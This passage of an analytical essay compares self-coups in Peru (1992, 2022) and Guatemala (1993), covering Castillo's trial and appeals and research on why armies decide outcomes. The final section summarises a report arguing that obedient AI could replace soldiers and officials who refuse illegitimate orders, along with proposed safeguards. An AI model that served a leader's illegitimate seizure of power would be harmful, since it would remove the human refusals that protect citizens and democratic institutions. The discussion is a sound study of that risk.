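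According to the Constitutional Tribunal's *Sentencia 146/2026* (2026), the judges changed the offence because the prosecutors had failed to prove the organisation that rebellion requires. No police or army unit had moved on Castillo's orders, so there was no organised force to prove. The people who refused to cooperate with Castillo therefore probably also reduced his sentence.

The defence objected that it could not prepare against an accusation the prosecutors had not made, and that the judges were no longer impartial. The panel replied that the facts were the same and the offence was less serious, and that it had given the parties notice and a chance to offer new evidence. It compared the change to convicting someone of theft instead of robbery.

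Conspiracy also raises the question of whether anyone else was involved, because it takes at least two people. Castillo has said that the decision was his alone and that his ministers did not know about it. If that is true, there was no conspiracy, however illegal the speech was. Chávez's messages and the television crew therefore matter more to this charge than to rebellion. But a message summoning ministers to the palace does not show what they knew about the speech.

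### Objections to the removal and arrest

Castillo's lawyers argue more broadly that the speech had no legal effect. In their view, it was void and could not be a crime because the cabinet had not approved it and nobody carried it out. The Tribunal answered that the speech was an order from the head of state, who was also supreme commander of the armed forces and police, rather than a symbolic act. This is persuasive up to a point, since disobedience does not make an illegal order harmless. But it does not settle which crime the order amounted to, which the Tribunal left to the criminal courts.

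The lawyers have stronger points about procedure. Congress did not notify Castillo of the charge of moral incapacity or summon him to defend himself. In *Exp. N.° 02404-2023-PHC/TC*, another case before the Tribunal, they also claimed that Congress lacked the necessary votes. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has said the same, according to Mexico Solidarity's *Sheinbaum Backs UN Resolution on Pedro Castillo*. The 101 votes were well above the 87 needed for removal. The claim probably refers to a rule that Congress needs the agreement of four-fifths of its members, or 104, to skip the waiting period and vote at once. It is unclear whether this rule applied, since Congress had already planned a vacancy vote for that day.

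The arrest is open to a similar objection. Under articles 99 and 100 of the constitution, Congress must formally accuse a president before a criminal court can try him. Congress lifted this protection only on 12 December, five days after police detained Castillo, and it skipped the usual committee stages. The defence also says that the vote to remove Castillo and his arrest both happened at 13:45, and that he still had presidential immunity. The prosecutors place the vote about twenty minutes before the arrest.

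The Supreme Court answered that Castillo had been caught in the act. His speech had been broadcast nationwide, and police stopped him on his way to an embassy. In the court's view, senior officials have no immunity from arrest in such cases, and the slow committee procedure is meant for hidden crimes that need investigation. Congress still had to authorise the prosecution, but could do so quickly.

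The Tribunal went further, holding that Castillo stopped being the lawful president when he announced a government outside the constitution, and that Congress's vote merely declared what had already happened. On that view, neither the missing notice nor the exact minute of the arrest matters. The doctrine is sweeping because it lets other institutions treat a president as having left office before anyone has heard his defence. The Tribunal also had a stake in the matter, because Castillo's speech had placed it under reorganisation and Congress had replaced six of its seven members in May 2022. The Supreme Court's argument is narrower and justifies the arrest better.

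In April 2026, the Tribunal dismissed Castillo's petition about the rebellion charge by five votes to two. The dissenters said that the case deserved a public hearing, but did not say that he should go free.

### Foreign support and the UN opinion

Governments in the region had been divided since 2022. Mexico, Argentina, Bolivia and Colombia issued a joint statement calling Castillo a victim of undemocratic harassment, and Honduras described his removal as a coup. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, nonetheless said Castillo had been wrong to try to dissolve Congress. Brazil's president-elect, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also on the left, considered the removal constitutional. The United States, Spain and the secretary-general of the OAS rejected Castillo's attempt.

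In July 2026 the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, a panel of independent experts, found Castillo's detention arbitrary, as Saavedra (2026) reported in *Pedro Castillo tras informe del Grupo de Trabajo de la ONU*. Castillo says the group also called for his immediate release. The opinion came out just before Keiko Fujimori took office as president. She is Alberto Fujimori's daughter, and Castillo had beaten her in the 2021 election.

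According to *Pedro Castillo seguirá en prisión por golpe de Estado* (Vega Lavado, 2026), a Peruvian court refused to release Castillo on the basis of the opinion, holding that the opinion was not binding and that Congress's vacancy resolution was valid. His lawyers appealed, and *PJ dejó al voto la apelación de sentencia* (Vega Lavado, 2026) reports that a higher court in Lima heard the case in September. The opinion criticises his detention, which is a separate question from whether he attempted a coup.

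### The pending appeal

Castillo's appeal against his conviction has moved slowly. In September 2026 he complained that it had been at the Supreme Court since 7 January and that a judge's withdrawal had just delayed it again, according to Crónica Viva's *Pedro Castillo pide declarar ante la Corte Suprema* (2026). The court admitted the appeals on 22 October. Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026) reported that his lawyers want an acquittal or an annulment of the trial. Prosecutors and the state's lawyers have also appealed.

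When the court admitted the appeals, it asked prosecutors to document when and why conspiracy to rebel had stopped being part of their investigation. Congress had authorised them in 2022 to pursue it as an alternative to rebellion, but they left it out of the indictment, and the trial judges later revived it. Romero Calle (2026), in *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente*, reported that the appeal judges saw this as a serious violation of due process and would annul the conviction and order a new trial. The court's request shows that its judges are taking the problem seriously, but they have not ruled.

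Torres and Huerta remain free because their sentences take effect only if the court confirms them, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). Castillo has been in custody since his arrest. *Pedro Castillo* (Chávez Cardoza, 2026) reports that on 7 December 2026, four years after the speech, the court said the parties were still offering evidence and it had not set a hearing date. Even an annulment might not free him soon. The Supreme Court has upheld his pre-trial detention in a separate corruption case until March 2027, according to Panamericana Televisión's *Corte Suprema ratifica ampliación de prisión preventiva contra Pedro Castillo* (2026).

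## Why both attempts failed, and the related argument about AI

Soldiers, officials and the public responded very differently to the three self-coups.

| | Peru, April 1992 | Guatemala, May–June 1993 | Peru, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Closed Congress the same night | Went along at first, then removed Serrano on the eighth day | Refused within two hours |
| Police | Backed Fujimori at once | Enforced the decree from the first morning | Left Congress open and detained Castillo after two hours |
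| Cabinet | Two ministers resigned, the rest stayed | Defence minister sat beside Serrano, then dropped him | Several ministers resigned soon after the speech |
| Courts | Troops occupied the Palace of Justice the same night, and Fujimori dismissed the top judges | Constitutional Court voided the decree the same day | Constitutional Tribunal rejected the attempt the same day |
| Business | Did not organise against Fujimori | Joined the opposition and agreed a succession with the army by the eighth day | Had no time to act |
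| Public | 71 percent approved in a Lima poll two days later | Some defied the decree early, but the main demonstration came after Serrano had left | Castillo's supporters protested after his arrest |
| Foreign governments | Threatened to cut aid, and OAS ministers met on the ninth day | Washington suspended aid on the third day, and an OAS mission arrived on the fifth | Disagreed with each other, too late to affect the outcome |

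It is hard to tell from Castillo's failure whose refusal mattered most, because nearly everyone deserted him within two hours. In Guatemala the refusals came one at a time. Serrano was still president after judges, election officials and the US government had turned against him, and he lost office only when the army turned against him too. But the army may have done so because of everything that had already gone wrong, so its decision was not necessarily the decisive one.

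### How often self-coups succeed

Pion-Berlin and colleagues looked for a pattern across many countries. They started from the University of Illinois Cline Center's dataset of 943 coups and self-coups between 1949 and 2019. Some of the events the Center had labelled self-coups looked to them more like ordinary coups, so they removed these and kept 31.

They then sorted the cases by type of government, using a second dataset. Self-coups succeeded in 18 of 21 cases under dictatorships, 2 of 7 in presidential democracies, and both cases in parliamentary democracies. The rows of their table add up to 33 cases, not 31. The extra two may be El Salvador in 2020 and the United States in 2021, since the table runs to 2021, two years beyond the Cline data.

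Dictators often have legislatures and courts that approve whatever they want. The researchers therefore studied only nine attempts in detail, all in countries that were at least minimally democratic. For each, they recorded what the leader wanted, which institution he attacked, who helped him, what the army did and how the attempt ended.

The army supported the president in Pakistan in 1958, Uruguay in 1973 and Peru in 1992, and all three attempts succeeded. It did not support the president in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, Ecuador in 2005, the Gambia in 2016 or the United States in 2021, and all five failed. The exception is El Salvador, where President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature in 2020 with about 50 armed soldiers and police to demand approval of a loan. He had the army's support but withdrew his threat a few days later when the Supreme Court ruled against him.

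Three of the four presidents with military support succeeded, and none of the five without it did. Three successes can be distributed among nine cases in 84 ways, only four of which put all three among the presidents with army support. If army support made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur by chance about one time in twenty. That is suggestive for such a small sample, but the researchers knew how each attempt had ended when they classified what the army had done, which could have influenced their judgement.

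Newer datasets give a very different success rate. Chin and Wright (2024), in Asia Times, counted 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 and found that more than four out of five succeeded. Their broad definition includes attempts to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office, which made up about 40 percent of their cases. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration, and about a fifth of the leaders suspended or annulled the constitution. Serrano and Castillo therefore chose a less common method, though Chin and Wright do not say whether it fails more often.

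In the doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Qi (2024) counts 83 "autocoups" between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. But Qi uses the word for any leader illegally extending their time in office, in dictatorships as well as democracies, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when an elected president closes Congress mid-term.

High success rates may also reflect which leaders decide to try. Chin and Wright point out that a leader who attempts a self-coup presumably expects it to work. Presidents who know their generals would refuse to back them mostly stay within the law, so they never appear in the data. On this reading, Serrano and Castillo were unusual because they misjudged how much support they had.

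### Did the army cause the failures?

Pion-Berlin and colleagues published their article in April 2022, eight months before Castillo's speech, so his attempt is a new test of their finding. The army refused and the attempt failed, as they would have predicted. But the test was easy to pass, because the police, the cabinet and Congress also abandoned Castillo, and a theory that stressed any of them would also have predicted failure.

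Guatemala is a harder test because the army went along at first. The researchers' table records that the army "refuses to support president" and lists Serrano as the only perpetrator, which poorly describes a week that began with the defence minister at Serrano's side. Ecuador's army first tolerated a president's attack on the Supreme Court and later escorted him out of the palace, and the table describes it as withdrawing its support. That description would fit Guatemala better.

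Changing the label would not change the count, because Serrano had lost the army by the end, but it would expose a weakness in the method. Someone classifying the Guatemalan army on 26 May would probably have recorded it as supportive and predicted success. If researchers classify an army by its final position, the finding is nearly circular, because an army that removes the president is counted as opposed and also makes the attempt fail.

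The larger problem is that an army may desert a president because the attempt is already failing, since officers do not want to be on the losing side. Chin and Wright write that large protests can make officers nervous enough to defect, and that foreign condemnation can help reverse a self-coup. In that case, other people's refusals cause the failure, and the army's refusal is its last step. A third factor, such as a weak legal case, could also turn officers and civilians against the president at the same time.

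The timing in Peru favours the view that the army acted independently. The day before the speech, the head of the Joint Command prepared his commanders for a conflict, so he could not have been reacting to the ministers' resignations. He may still have known that Castillo was politically weak, since Congress was about to hold its third vote on removing him.

In Guatemala the order of events fits the opposite view, because the attempt was already in serious trouble when the generals abandoned it. Serrano had failed to find anyone to run an election, the currency had fallen, and exporters feared losing access to the American market.

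But the army had also helped to create that trouble by doing so little. A fully committed army could have occupied the Constitutional Court on the first day, as Peruvian troops occupied the Palace of Justice in 1992, and many of the later refusals would have had no court ruling to rely on. The army's half-hearted support and civilians' defiance therefore probably reinforced each other.

Military support does not settle the outcome by itself, because presidents who had it have still failed. Bukele's failure in El Salvador is a limited example, since he wanted a loan approved and had only threatened to dissolve the legislature. In South Korea, elite units moved to occupy key institutions after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute. Yoon still had to back down within hours, after all 190 legislators present, including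 18 from his own party, voted to end martial law.

### Rival explanations

Pion-Berlin and colleagues concede in a note that unpopularity may have contributed to the failure of Donald Trump's attempt in 2021. Unpopularity explains less about Guatemala and Peru. Fujimori's high approval surely helped him, but a large minority of Peruvians also approved of Castillo's attempt to dissolve Congress, and their approval did not help him in the two hours his attempt lasted. Few Guatemalans regretted the closure of their Congress. The public held the legislature in contempt in all three cases, so this contempt cannot explain why only Fujimori's attempt succeeded. A president's popularity may still influence officers, who have to consider whether crowds will resist them.

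Poor preparation fits Castillo's failure well. LatinNews comments that it was unclear who he thought would support him. According to prosecutors, he gave the police chief his orders only after the speech, whereas Fujimori apparently settled such matters in advance. But much of the preparation for a self-coup consists of winning over officers, so this explanation overlaps heavily with the one about the army. More time probably would not have saved Castillo either, given how firmly the head of the Joint Command had prepared to resist. Serrano failed even though he had persuaded his defence minister to appear with him.

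The courts mattered in Guatemala, but their rulings took time to have an effect. Serrano stayed in office for a week after the first ruling, and the army complied only after the second. The rulings gave the generals a respectable reason to change sides, whether or not it was their real one. In Peru in 2022, the military and police commanders relied directly on the text of article 134 of the constitution. A clear constitutional rule can evidently serve the same purpose as a court ruling when the president has obviously broken it.

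Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, recommends channels through which armies and parliaments can refer a doubtful order to a judicial authority, because officers cannot be expected to judge for themselves whether every order is constitutional. The Guatemalan court improvised something similar when it ordered the defence minister to enforce its ruling. Such a channel would be little use if the president had already replaced the judges, as Fujimori did.

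A self-coup can fail without sanctions or pressure from business, since Castillo's collapsed before either could have any effect. Foreign pressure was not enough to stop Fujimori in 1992. It changed how he rebuilt the legislature but left him in power. Foreign pressure probably did matter in Guatemala, because exporters had influence with the generals. Grewal gives a similar example from Brazil in 2022, where American pressure reportedly convinced the generals not to help President Jair Bolsonaro stay in power. In both Guatemala and Brazil, foreign governments succeeded by changing what the army wanted to do.

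Grewal also argues that a professional army that stays out of politics is more likely to obey a president who tells it to close parliament than an army with a history of political involvement, which has fewer qualms about refusing. Officers in a professional army have learned to defer to civilians and may regard refusal as political interference. If the army has been neglected, it is also easier to win over with promotions and posts. Grewal uses this argument to explain why Tunisian soldiers shut the parliament for President Kais Saied in 2021.

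Guatemala fits this theory, since officers had run the country for much of the period before 1986. Peru in 1992 fits less well, because the army obeyed Fujimori even though some officers had drafted plans to replace the civilian government only a few years earlier. Grewal's point about self-interest explains that case better, since Fujimori offered the army powers that Congress was resisting. Grewal includes Peru in 2022 among the armies that refused, but not among his examples of politicised ones.

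In Gretchen Helmke's account of self-coups, which Pion-Berlin and colleagues discuss, a president may attempt one because they wrongly believe that no deal with the legislature is possible. Castillo is a good example. He feared removal, but his opponents probably lacked the votes until his speech gave them a majority.

Serrano's mistake is harder to establish. His pact with two other parties had collapsed and he feared impeachment, so he may have been right that no deal was available, but he was wrong about what would happen when he gave the order. Helmke's account therefore explains why the two men took the risk better than it explains why they lost, since Fujimori also faced a hostile Congress and his self-coup succeeded.

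The evidence supports a more modest version of the finding about armies. Neither president could keep Congress closed for long without people willing to use force for him, and in both countries those people eventually refused. Popularity, court rulings and trade sanctions mattered mainly when they changed those people's minds. The Guatemalan army probably needed that persuasion, while the Peruvian commanders in 2022 seem to have needed very little.

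### AI and the need for cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, including robots that can do everything a soldier does. The report mentions neither the Guatemalan nor the Peruvian attempt.

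Enforcement is the clearest case, since loyal machines could have closed Peru's Congress when the police did not. They would not have to replace a whole army; 60 soldiers were enough to overthrow the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. AI could also take over administrative work, such as running the election that Guatemala's tribunal refused to organize, which is why Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about electoral commissions.

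AI could not supply a genuine court ruling or foreign recognition. But the Guatemalan ruling took effect only when the defence minister obeyed it, and machines built to follow Serrano's orders would have kept following them despite the ruling. Foreign governments could still impose sanctions, but fewer people inside the country would be able to act on them.

As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose training AI to obey the law, dividing control of military systems among several people, and buying those systems from more than one developer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in *Claude's Constitution* how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave. In a passage quoted in the California Law Review's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, they compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and they tell Claude to refuse to help concentrate power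 illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. They don't mention any historical case in the passage.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that obeying the law is difficult when authorities disagree about what it is. Guatemala's defence minister had conflicting instructions from the president and the court. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection, without fully endorsing it, that leaders could use the safeguards as an excuse to put their own allies in charge of AI companies.
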